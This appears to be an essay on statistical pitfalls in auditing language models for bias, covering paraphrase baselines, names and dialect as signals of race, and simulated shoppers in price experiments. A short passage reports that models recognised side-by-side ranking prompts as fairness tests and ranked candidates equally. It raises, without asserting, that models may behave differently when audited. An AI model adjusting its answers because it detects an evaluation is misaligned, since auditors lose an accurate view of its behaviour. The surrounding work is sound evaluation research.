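The flip rates are almost the same, so a test comparing them would find no difference. Yet the model sends 15 fewer patients to the clinic when they are women. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 15 going the same way would be about 1 in 16,000. This calculation is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose answers changed. It works even with a single run of each version, though it can miss effects that go in opposite directions for different patients.

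In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases based on hospital records and had five models rate their urgency. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of the pairs, more than any other model, but almost equally in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in only 11.7%, but it gave the woman the less urgent rating 1.34 times as often as the man. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this ratio was 2.15. Ranking the models by how often their ratings changed would therefore wrongly identify Nemotron-3-Super as the most biased against women.

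Young and Matthews also swapped the patient's gender without changing the name. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.57, but Gemini's was 1.00, so Gemini's bias appeared only when the name changed too.

To measure direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression. They apply it to short professional biographies of professors and nurses, asking a model which of the two each person is. The outcome is the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". For each biography, they subtract the log-odds for the paraphrased text from the log-odds for the gender-swapped text, and fit

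differenceᵢ = β dᵢ + errorᵢ

where d is +1 if the swap made the text female and −1 if it made the text male. If swapping words in either direction simply made "professor" more likely, the two halves of this balanced set would cancel and β would be zero.

They found a β of about −0.5 for both models tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Making a biography female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by half a unit, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. But the log-odds typically vary by 15 to 20 units, so few biographies start close to 50%, and for Qwen3-32B the swap's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the paraphrase's. With 4,472 biographies, the directional effect is still beyond reasonable doubt.

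A consistent direction of change still doesn't prove that the target factor caused it, because the wording may differ consistently too. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, inserted racial labels into simple sentences and had models classify the sentiment. Most of the models they trained for the task wrongly classified sentences with "White" as negative more often than average. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect this happens because people rarely write "a White cartoonist" when they could write "a cartoonist". A baseline of ordinary paraphrases would not reveal this effect, since none contains an equally unusual phrase.

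### Seventy decisions about people

Direction matters most for Yang and colleagues' re-analysis of DiscrimEval, an audit by the AI company Anthropic. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues wrote 70 questions about decisions such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job. They varied the person's age, race and gender, and measured how the log-odds of "yes" differed from those for a 60-year-old white man. Anthropic's model Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and to disfavour people over 60.

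Yang and colleagues ran the same questions on two Llama models, comparing 14 other descriptions with the description of the 60-year-old white man. The raw effects resembled those for Claude. In the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 descriptions changed the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did.

All of these tests were non-directional. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression does not apply as directly to these descriptions as it does to a swap between male and female, because each description is a separate category. But they had the log-odds for every description and its matched paraphrase, so they could have tested whether the average signed difference was zero. The published results suggest this test would matter. In the larger model, the description closest to significance was an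 age of 20, with p = 0.007 against a threshold of 0.0036, although its average effect on the log-odds was only +0.06. Describing the person as Black had a much larger average effect, but its lowest p-value was 0.032.

This is partly because a divergence gives little weight to shifts in answers that are already nearly certain. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.98 only to 0.99. Tamkin and colleagues used log-odds for this reason.

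To test the effect of wording, they also rewrote the questions in six styles, including a bulleted list, an emotional appeal and a sloppy message with typing errors, and compared the demographic groups again within each style. The effects varied in size but kept much the same direction. Random sensitivity to wording would not produce such a consistent pattern. The re-analysis therefore gives little reason to doubt the original finding, and Yang and colleagues themselves say that it does not contradict the result for Claude 2.0.

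### When an edit does not exceed the baseline

The paraphrases may change more than the wording. The longest published paraphrase of the sneezing vignette adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which a doctor might well consider relevant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical text is certain to preserve its meaning. They argue that changes in meaning make the baseline larger, so their tests are conservative. That is reassuring when an edit exceeds the baseline, but in most of their medical results it did not, and a baseline that is too large could hide a real effect.

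A second baseline addresses much of this objection for the gender edits. Instead of paraphrasing, Yang and colleagues added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment," which leaves the symptoms unchanged. The effect of the gender edits did not exceed this baseline either.

The small number of vignettes is a more serious problem. Suppose paraphrases flip 5% of the answers and gender swaps flip 10%, independently of each other. With 100 vignettes, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, and the corrected threshold is about 2.6. A gender swap could therefore double the flip rate and usually go undetected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the limited power but point to simulations in which the Jensen–Shannon divergence detected effects far more often than the flip rate did. But the simulated effects pushed answers up or down at random, so the simulations don't show how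 well the method detects a small push in one direction.

Effects should be easier to detect in models that are less sensitive to wording. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models and found that larger size and fine-tuning both reduce this sensitivity. The MedQA results fit this pattern, since the larger model changed fewer answers overall and was the one in which gender stood out from the baseline. Some of the sensitivity may also come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to methods such as rigid answer matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing.

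Even with unlimited data, equal flip rates would not show that the gender swap and the paraphrase change answers for the same reason. "He" and "she" are both so common that swapping them may have little effect on a model apart from changing the patient's gender. Gender could then account for most of the 14.9% flip rate for the swap, while subtle changes in the description of symptoms could account for the 14.1% rate for the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues accept that a null result means only that they could not distinguish the edit from the baseline.

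A researcher could separate these explanations by writing each question in ten ways and swapping the gender in every one. If the answer changes with the gender in all ten, the particular wording is unlikely to be the reason. If it changes in only three, with no consistent direction, the model is probably so close to undecided that almost any edit would change its answer.

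## Names, dialect and labels as signals of race

Swapping "he" for "she" indicates a patient's gender almost explicitly, but few texts state a person's race, so researchers usually signal it with a name. The method comes from studies of human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. Eight additional years of experience raised the callback rate by about the same 3.2 percentage points.

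The names were assigned to résumés at random, so they must have caused the gap. Whether race caused it depends on what else employers inferred from the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds.

### Race and class in the same name

To choose the names, they searched birth records for names far more common in one group than in the other. They then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were common among African-Americans but which many people did not recognise as African-American. This manipulation check tested only whether the names conveyed race.

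Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people to guess race from names and found that the class associated with a name affects the answer. In New York, children named DaQuan and children named Jabari are about equally likely to have Black mothers (92%), but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57% of the Jabaris' mothers. Respondents recognised a Black name as Black 91.8% of the time if it was typical of the least educated mothers, and 59.5% of the time if it was typical of the most educated. The pattern for White names was weaker and reversed (64.0% and 75.7%, respectively).

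Picking the names most recognisable as Black or White tends to pair Black names from less educated families with White names from more educated ones. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) used Gaddis's data to pick names this way for an audit of language models in *What's in a Name?*. This makes the racial signal clearer but probably also widens the difference in class.

Gaddis shows that class influences which names people recognise as Black, but does not show what class people infer from a name. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested this too in *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark that gives language models descriptions of job applicants, borrowers and patients in which the only demographic information is one of 30 names. Ten volunteers rated each name on its own. They recognised the intended race every time, so the names passed the usual manipulation check. But they also judged the person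 to be of lower social status in 56% of the ratings of Black names and in none of the ratings of White names. They judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings, and found Black names less familiar than the others.

Four language models also identified the race every time, but their status ratings differed widely. One classified 93% of the Black names as lower status, and another classified none of them that way. The same list of names can therefore be a different treatment for each model.

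Class could account for much of the gap in the résumé experiment. Suppose that a Black name lowers an applicant's callback rate by 1 percentage point because of race alone, that seeming lower status lowers it by 4 points, and that employers read names as the ten volunteers did. The gap would then be 1 + 0.56 × 4 = 3.24 points, almost exactly what Bertrand and Mullainathan found.

They had two reasons to doubt such an explanation. First, the number of callbacks a name received had little to do with the typical education of the mothers who chose it. Second, an address in a wealthier neighbourhood raised callbacks, but by no more for African-American names than for White ones. If employers had been inferring poverty from the name, a good address should have countered that inference and narrowed the gap. The address evidence is more convincing because employers saw the address but may not have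 known which mothers choose which names.

For some purposes it doesn't matter why a name changes a model's output. Salinas and colleagues asked six language models for advice about named people, such as what salary to offer or how much to pay for a used bicycle. Names associated with White men usually got the best outcomes and those associated with Black women the worst, although adding a relevant figure, such as the bicycle's estimated value, removed most of the differences. They say they measured the effect of names, not of race. They add that US law distinguishes treating people differently because of their race from applying a practice that disadvantages one race more without good justification. Using a model that gives worse advice about people called Lakisha could be such a practice, whatever the model associates with the name.

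### Four signals of the same race

If an audit is really measuring the effect of race, other signals of the same race should give much the same result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts to three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer's or landlord's conduct was illegal. The right answer never depended on race. The researchers signalled the user's race in four ways:

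| Signal | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Name | Added a note that the user is called, say, Tyrone |
| Dialect | Rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English |
| Earlier conversation | Put a real exchange between a chatbot and a Black or White user before the request |
| Label | Added a note that the user is, say, a Black male |

For each request, they measured how far a signal moved the model's answer from its answer without any signal. They then checked whether different signals of the same race moved the same requests in the same way:

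| Signals compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Two collections of conversations | 0.92 |
| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of signal | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of signal | 0.49 |

The way a prompt signalled race mattered more than the race it signalled. The correlation was 0.98 when prompts signalled different races in the same way, but 0.66 when they signalled the same race in different ways.

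The exact correlations are hard to interpret because the researchers measured every change from the same one to three answers per request. If those answers happened to be low for a request, every signal would seem to raise the answer. Even if no signal had any effect, two lists of names, each averaged over 100 names, would have a correlation close to 1, because both would mostly reflect chance variation in those shared answers. Dialect and names would have a correlation of about 0.7, because each request had only one dialect version to average. Dialect's correlation may therefore be low partly because it had fewer versions.

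A direct comparison of Black and White users avoids much of this difficulty. For each of the nine combinations of task and model, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. In eight of the nine, the ratio favoured Black users with at least one signal and White users with another, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

Some of these reversals are too small to matter in practice. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratios ranged from 0.999 to 1.018, which on a $90,000 salary means from $90 less to about $1,600 more for Black users. For OLMo 2, they ranged from 0.920 to 1.006, or from $7,200 less to $540 more, so an auditor's choice of signal could determine whether she reported a serious disparity or almost none.

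The researchers also compared the verdict from each signal with the majority verdict for the same task and model. Of 71 single-signal verdicts about race, 23 (32.4%) disagreed with the majority. Some of these signals showed no difference when most of the others did, so the share that got the direction backwards is smaller. Dialect disagreed most often, in six of the nine combinations of task and model. Names rarely disagreed, partly because each of the three lists of names counted separately toward the majority.

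### Does the model notice?

Tonneau and colleagues propose two reasons for the inconsistency. One is that some signals barely register as signals of race. They showed each model the same prompts again and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black signal for which the model answered "Black":

| Signal | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
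|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Earlier conversation (two collections) | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

When a model so rarely infers race from a name, a test that uses names can hide a large effect of race. With one of the lists, Llama 3.1 answered "Black" for about 5% of the prompts with Black names and just under 2% of those with White names, a difference of about three points. Even if inferring that a user was Black lowered the chance of a "yes" by 30 points, replacing a White name with a Black one would lower it by only about one point through that inference.

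These figures differ sharply from the perfect recognition in *AgentFairBench*, which gave the models only a first name and surname. Tonneau and colleagues used only a first name, within a request on another subject. A manipulation check should therefore use the same prompts as the experiment. Even then, a model's answer to a direct question about race may not reflect what influences its advice.

The second reason is that the signals also change other features of the prompt, such as its reading level. Without a signal, the requests average a reading level of about US school grade 6. Earlier conversations raise it by about five grades and lengthen a typical prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288. Labels and names raise it by between one and two grades, and dialect lowers it by 0.7 of a grade.

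Adding a note about a name lengthens the prompt for both Black and White users, so the effect of that change largely cancels when the two groups are compared. Dialect prompts are compared with the original request in standard English, so the changes that dialect makes to the prompt remain in the comparison. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its advice more than any other model's. Its ratios were 1.08 for medical questions, 1.04 for legal questions and 0.92 for salaries. People who write in the dialect would get different advice, but this evidence does not suggest that the model had to infer their race first.

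### Why inferred race may not be the cause

Tonneau and colleagues then asked which predicts the advice better, the race that the prompt signalled or the race that the model inferred. For each task and model, they fitted

answer = α + β₁ × inferred race + β₂ × signalled race + β₃ × reading grade + error

with a separate α for each request. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, β₁ was $1,239 and β₂ was $238. Inferred race had a significant coefficient in seven of the nine regressions, and in those it was larger than the coefficient for signalled race. They conclude that the models' behaviour follows their own inferences more closely than the intended signal.

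That is a fair description of the correlations, but β₁ is not the effect of inferring a race. The researchers chose the signals, whereas the inference came afterwards and depended on the signal. Whatever makes a model read one name as Black and another as White may also affect its advice directly. Imagine a model that recommends salaries purely according to how high-status a name sounds, and infers that a user is Black only from lower-status Black names:

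| Names | Race inferred | Salary recommended |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | $90,000 |
| Black, higher status | White | $90,000 |
| Black, lower status | Black | $88,000 |

The regression fits these data perfectly with β₁ = −$2,000 and β₂ = 0. Only status affects the salary, so changing whether the model classifies a user as Black would change nothing, although β₁ makes it look as if that classification lowers the salary. The zero for β₂ is also misleading, because if half of the Black names are lower status, giving a user a Black name lowers the salary by $1,000 on average.

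Some published coefficients change between analyses in a way that fits this problem. For OLMo 2's legal advice, the coefficient for inferring a Black user is −0.015 on its own and +0.048 once signalled race and reading grade are in the regression. For Llama 3.1's salary advice, it is +$427 across all signals but −$11,057 among the dialect prompts. The dialect analysis has no separate α for each request, so it compares people applying for different jobs. The negative coefficient may therefore arise because Llama 3.1 classified applicants for lower-paid jobs as Black more often.

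An experimenter could better control the race a model infers by combining names with racial labels. For example, the note could describe some users called Lakisha as Black and others as White. This would show whether the name still matters when the stated race is fixed, although a model might also react to an unusual combination.

### Better applications under White names

An earlier benchmark about charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested whether five models also do this in hiring, lending and medical triage. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before collecting any data. They took 12 profiles for each domain from *AgentFairBench* and presented every profile under each of 40 names. The models rated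 the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names (95% interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more). A gap of 3.2 points, like the one among employers in Boston and Chicago, would have been easy to detect. Results from the lending and triage rankings were less precise and could not rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid benchmark.

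One of their additional tests did seem to show a large bias. To see whether the wording of the instructions mattered, they repeated part of the hiring test with two reworded versions:

| Instructions | Average rating, Black names | Average rating, White names | Difference in the quality of the applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | 0.00 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.43 |
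| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.44 |
| First rewording, names reassigned | 3.23 | 3.17 | 0.00 |
| Second rewording, names reassigned | 3.27 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

With the new wording, applications with Black names scored about 0.4 points lower, but a difference in application quality accounts for the whole gap. The two groups of names were no longer on the same applications. The applications with Black names had an average baseline rating of 2.96, and those with White names 3.39. In the main experiment, where every name appeared on every application, both averages were 3.18. The apparent bias disappeared when the researchers reassigned the names so that each application had the same number of names from each group.

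A fault in the schedule caused this. For example, a study might deal 40 names to 12 applications in turn, restarting each list when it runs out. If the names rotate through four groups, White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, the first application gets names 1, 13, 25, 37, 9 and so on. These are all White names, because 12 and 40 are both multiples of 4. Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule had a common factor of this kind, which tied groups of names to particular applications.

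The edit changed only the name, but the schedule made the application a confounder, as length was for the film reviews. Giving every application every name, or at least the same number of names from each group, would remove this confounding. Randomising the names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, achieves the same balance on average, but with only 12 applications, chance could still leave a noticeable imbalance.

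### Other ways to misread the result

A model can also appear unbiased because it doesn't distinguish good applicants from bad ones. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant work experience. A model that rated every applicant three out of five would show no racial difference in its ratings. This doesn't explain Vohra and Ravikiran's results, because their models' hiring ratings varied widely between applications. But Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether the models associated the names with race, so their results may be due to names that signaled race only weakly.

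In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used both names and explicit labels. They expected names to reveal a bias that labels would lead a model to suppress, but they found no such bias. In their larger study, with 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. A weak signal probably does not explain these results, because labels convey race much more reliably than names. The results for opioid decisions were less conclusive, because the smaller first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

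Comparing several groups at once can create the opposite error. An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the typical gap between two runs of the same prompt. Morla and colleagues took the result, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial bias. But the range of six random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.53 standard deviations, while the range of two draws averages 1.13. The ratio would therefore be about 2.25 even with no bias. After correcting this, they still found small but consistent differences in some of the hiring tests, with the names of White men scoring lowest.

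A model may also recognise that it is being audited. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also did this when the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a racial preference. But when asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described both kinds of comparison as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on groups in which the applications also differed in quality, which the models rarely described as such a test.

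### Can race be a treatment at all?

So far, the difficulty has been to find a signal that conveys race and nothing else. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that no such signal could exist, because the social meanings of race are what make it race. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To measure the effect of race, a researcher needs two applicants who differ in race and in nothing else that matters.
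2. Race is not a physical trait that later acquired social meanings. Those meanings, including expectations about class, schooling and neighbourhood, are part of what race is.
3. If the researcher holds the meanings fixed, she removes part of race. If she lets them vary, the applicants differ in much more than one isolated trait.
4. The two applicants that the first step requires therefore cannot exist.

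Someone who thinks race is just ancestry or skin colour would reject the second step. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) also see race as socially constructed, but they would deny that research on its effects has to isolate all of it. They treat race as a bundle of elements, such as names, dialect, neighbourhood and skin colour. A researcher can assign some of these, or compare people of the same race who differ in one of them. On this view, a name-based audit measures the effect of a name, which is a real and well-defined part of how race operates, even though race as a whole is a compound treatment.

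Defenders of Kohler-Hausmann's view can reply that someone still has to decide what belongs in the bundle. In the invented calculation for the résumé experiment, race alone lowered callbacks by 1 point and the impression of lower status lowered them by another 2.24. The effect of race is 3.24 points if that impression is part of what it means to be seen as Black, and 1 point if class is separate. Sending more résumés would not settle which figure is right, just as no estimator could determine whether length is part of helpfulness.

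She could also object that the parts of the bundle change meaning when they are separated. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results give this some support, because good qualifications seem to have counted for less under an African-American name. A better résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names.

A defender of Sen and Wasow can point out that the researchers found this by varying names and qualifications separately. If one element changes the effect of another, an experiment that crosses them can measure by how much. A researcher can also report both 3.24 and 1, and say what each includes. This seems the better way to describe what a model responds to, since it produces claims that other people can test. But Kohler-Hausmann is right that such an experiment cannot show which of the two numbers should be called the effect of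 race, or whether a difference is unfair.

The disagreement matters for companies that offer to make hiring "blind". Drage and Mackereth, as summarised by Webster, criticise vendors who claim to have removed race and gender from their systems, because the claim treats race and gender as attributes that software can detach from an applicant. Deleting the name from a résumé leaves the address, the school and the way the person writes. Sen and Wasow's approach suggests removing these elements one at a time to see how much of the disparity remains.

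Gaddis's names show how hard it can be to separate race from class. A researcher who wants to hold class fixed could replace DaQuan with Jabari and compare Jabari with a White name common among mothers with similar education. But people recognise Black names from better-educated families as Black only about 60% of the time, so reducing the class difference also weakens the racial signal. Adding a racial label would make race clear again, but the prompt would look less like something a real applicant would write.

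## Prices in a simulated shop: what the model infers from an unexplained change

Changing only the price in a prompt may lead a language model playing a shopper to infer that other things are different too, because the prompt is its only source of information about the shop. This can happen even though a price seems much easier to change in isolation than a person's race, since it is a single number and every other word of the prompt can stay the same. Gui and Toubia (2025) show in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that such inferences can spoil a simulated price experiment. This matters in practice because many companies now sell simulated customers for market research.

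### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia chose a popular product from each of 40 grocery categories, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola or a 44-pound bag of dog food. They varied its price from 0% to 200% of its regular price, in steps of 20%. For each product and price, they told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer in a grocery store and asked it 50 times whether it would buy the product. About 1,000 people, recruited to represent the US population, answered a similar question about all 40 products, each at a random price.

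People bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases, averaged over the products, first rose with the price and then fell. This pattern held even without the zero price, which was probably rare in the model's training data.

The comparison slightly favours the people, because each of them saw 40 prices and the model saw one at a time. A person who was offered free bacon and then dog food for $58 would soon suspect the prices were arbitrary. Using only each person's first answer would make the comparison fairer and still leave about 90 answers at each price level.

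In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a simulated shopper who has come to buy diapers and can choose between brands generally buys Pampers less often as the price rises, so simulated demand does not always form an inverted U.

### What the model writes in the blanks

To find out what else changed with the price, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in blanks in a description of the shop. When the product cost more, the model wrote that the customer had paid more for it last time, that a competing brand cost more, and that the product would expire later. These are plausible guesses about real shops, but in an experiment, changing today's price cannot change what a customer paid last month.

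Such guesses can hide the effect of price. Suppose the probability of buying falls by 8 percentage points for each $1 increase in the product's price and rises by 5 points for each $1 increase in the competitor's price. If the model infers that the competitor charges 80 cents more for every dollar added to the product's price, the probability of buying falls by only 8 − 0.8 × 5 = 4 points per dollar. This is the same omitted-variable bias as in the restaurant reviews, but the omitted variable is an inferred price instead of an unrecorded concept.

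The filled-in blanks don't prove that the model relied on such guesses when it decided whether to buy. The question about past prices came in a separate prompt, and a model that has just read "$12" may write a similar number because it was asked for one. Asking for the guess and the decision in one prompt wouldn't prove it either, since writing down a competitor's price may make the model use a price it would otherwise have ignored.

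Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, provide better evidence. They told models to play people of a given age and sex, then had each simulated person talk to a chatbot that either praised or criticised a book or film. Afterwards, they asked about facts that the conversation could not have changed, such as the person's race. They call these questions negative controls, and measure how far the answers differ between the two conditions with the total variation distance:

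TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer | condition 1) − P(answer | condition 2)|

If 60% of simulated people support one of two parties after the first conversation and 45% do after the second, the distance is 0.15. Lin, Yun and colleagues found substantial distances in most models, both in this experiment and in a survey experiment. Although they had given the two conditions identical descriptions, the models in effect simulated different groups of people.

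They then took some of the characteristics the models had supplied and stated them in both conditions. The estimated effect of the conversation changed over the first few rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that the unstated characteristics had been influencing the answers. The change might also have come from drawing attention to those characteristics.

### Three readings of one prompt

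Gui and Toubia trace the problem to the words "is priced at", which can be read in two ways. The question could be how often customers buy when someone has set the price at a given level, P(Y | do(price)), or how often they buy when the price happens to be at that level, P(Y | price). Since models learn mostly from records of ordinary life, Gui and Toubia expect them to tend to use the second reading.

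They define a prompting strategy as a function s that turns each question into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers produce the same prompt:

s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p, although a₁ ≠ a₂

No model can then answer both questions correctly. A model f receives only p, so it gives the same answer, f(p), to both. If f(p) = a₁, its answer to the second question is wrong. A better model would have the same problem, because the input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the questions.

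The proof is sound, but it doesn't show which question a model answers. Nearly every prompt is also ambiguous by this definition. Even when a prompt describes a price experiment, the question could be about shoppers in Texas or shoppers in Ohio, and the two groups probably buy at different rates. So a researcher has to decide which ambiguities matter.

The observational question does not obviously lead to an inverted U either, since people in real shops tend to buy more of a product when it is discounted. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and asked it to reason step by step. It again produced an inverted U. Its written reasoning offers a clue, because it treated a price of zero as a probable mistake and a reason not to buy, which is a third reading of the prompt.

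A low price can also suggest poor quality. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models preferred more expensive options under some conditions, and in one extreme case a model seemed to equate a higher price with greater comfort.

### Stating more details

Stating what the model might otherwise infer improved the demand curve in Gui and Toubia's experiment but did not fully correct it. They generated 500 customers for each product, with details such as age, income and household size, and kept these details the same at every price.

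For Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia also told the model that a competing brand cost $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost $8.26 or less and refused it otherwise. Real customers are often inattentive and care about more than price, so Gui and Toubia conclude that mentioning the competitor made its price artificially important. They call this focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions.

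Part of the step may come from how the researchers sampled the answers. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so each simulated customer always gave the more likely answer. If every customer's probability of buying fell from 0.6 to 0.4 when Coca-Cola became the more expensive brand, the share who bought would drop from 100% to 0%. Sampling fifty answers per customer at a nonzero temperature would show whether the underlying change was that abrupt.

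*What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of sellers and buyers, offers separate evidence that stated details matter. When it removed the original price and the discount from the prompt, leaving only the final price, about 54% of the buyers' price sensitivity remained.

Gui and Toubia also simulated members of a research panel who had taken part in the same pricing study, adding facts about each person in a fixed order. They measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between the simulated and real shares of people who would buy, across all products and prices:

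| Facts stated about each person | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic facts | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| The same, plus two measures of impatience | 0.099 |
| The same, plus aversion to risk | 0.141 |
| 25 facts, including attitudes to the environment | 0.203 |
| All 30 facts, including personality | 0.193 |

The error more than halved with one relevant fact, then mostly rose as more were added. Focalism could explain the rise, but the facts were added in a single fixed order, so we can't tell which ones raised the error. The initial fall may not mean that the confounding had gone, because knowing that a person spends freely helps predict their purchases at any price.

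In their survey experiment, Lin, Yun and colleagues also found that stating generic facts such as region, income and education at first increased the differences between the simulated groups for several models. Adding religion, and then answers to questions closely related to the topic, reduced those differences.

Some of that reduction may be a statistical artefact. With 30 runs per condition and two equally likely answers, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10. If a fuller description makes 95% of the answers the same, chance produces only about 0.04, so the distance would fall even if there had been no real difference. Lin, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that small samples inflate the measure. Comparing two batches of runs from the same condition would measure this inflation.

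Adding details to a scenario can also create new ambiguities. Gui and Toubia describe a shopper who reads an article about sugar and then sees Coca-Cola for $4.99, with its sugar content and a soda tax displayed. A model can't infer whether the experimenter manipulated the price, the article or the sugar information.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model how the experiment is designed, which they call unblinding. Researchers usually hide the design from human participants so that they don't try to give the answers they think the researcher wants. The model plays a customer in the blinded prompt and an expert in predicting customer behaviour in the unblinded one. The unblinded prompt also states that the price was drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation.

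For GPT-4o-mini, unblinding cut the mean absolute error from 0.532 to 0.397. It also reduced the error for every other GPT model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

The blinded model's error of 0.532 is worse than that of a constant guess, since answering "50%" for every product and price could never be off by more than 0.5. The same guess would also beat the unblinded model, unless human purchase rates were typically below about 10% or above about 90%. The first remedy had much smaller errors, as low as 0.097, though with different people and prompts. Gui and Toubia do not compare the two remedies on the same data.

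A smaller error also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the effect of price. Suppose 80% of people buy at a low price, 50% at the regular price and 20% at a high one. A model that predicts 60%, 30% and 0% has an average error of 20 percentage points but gets the effect exactly right, while one that predicts 50% at every price has the same average error and predicts no effect.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out the relevant condition, which it credits to Perkowski. Write a model's answer for person i under condition z as

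simulated answer = human answer + ηᵢ + β_z + noise

Here ηᵢ is the model's error about person i, which is the same in both conditions, and β_z is the error due to condition z. Subtracting one condition from the other cancels ηᵢ but leaves β₁ − β₀, so the estimated effect is right on average only if β₀ and β₁ are equal. They differ in the simulated shop because the model infers different circumstances at different prices.

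### A new role as well as new information

The unblinded prompt changes both what the model is told about the prices and its role, from customer to forecaster, so the test of the remedy also includes an off-target change. The new role lets the researcher tell the forecaster about the design while the customer in the story stays blind to it. But the model might do better as a forecaster than as a pretend customer even without that information.

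Even a small change of role can affect a model's choice. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked models to choose between a cheap, slow flight and a faster, more expensive one. Adding one sentence that said only that the respondent was a consumer lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about 0.5. But inserting five blank lines instead lowered it to 0.593, so much of the sentence's effect could be sensitivity to any change in the prompt, as with the paraphrased medical questions. Such sensitivity is less likely to explain Gui and Toubia's result, because unblinding helped every model they tested.

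Kong and colleagues largely separate the effect of the role from the effect of the information. They kept the instruction to act as a customer and added an introduction explaining that the study varied prices from 0% to 200% of the regular price. GPT-4o's demand then fell steadily, from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest, and its reasoning now treated a zero price as a genuine offer. In all five models they report, the prompt with the introduction reproduced the human pattern, which the original prompt had failed to do.

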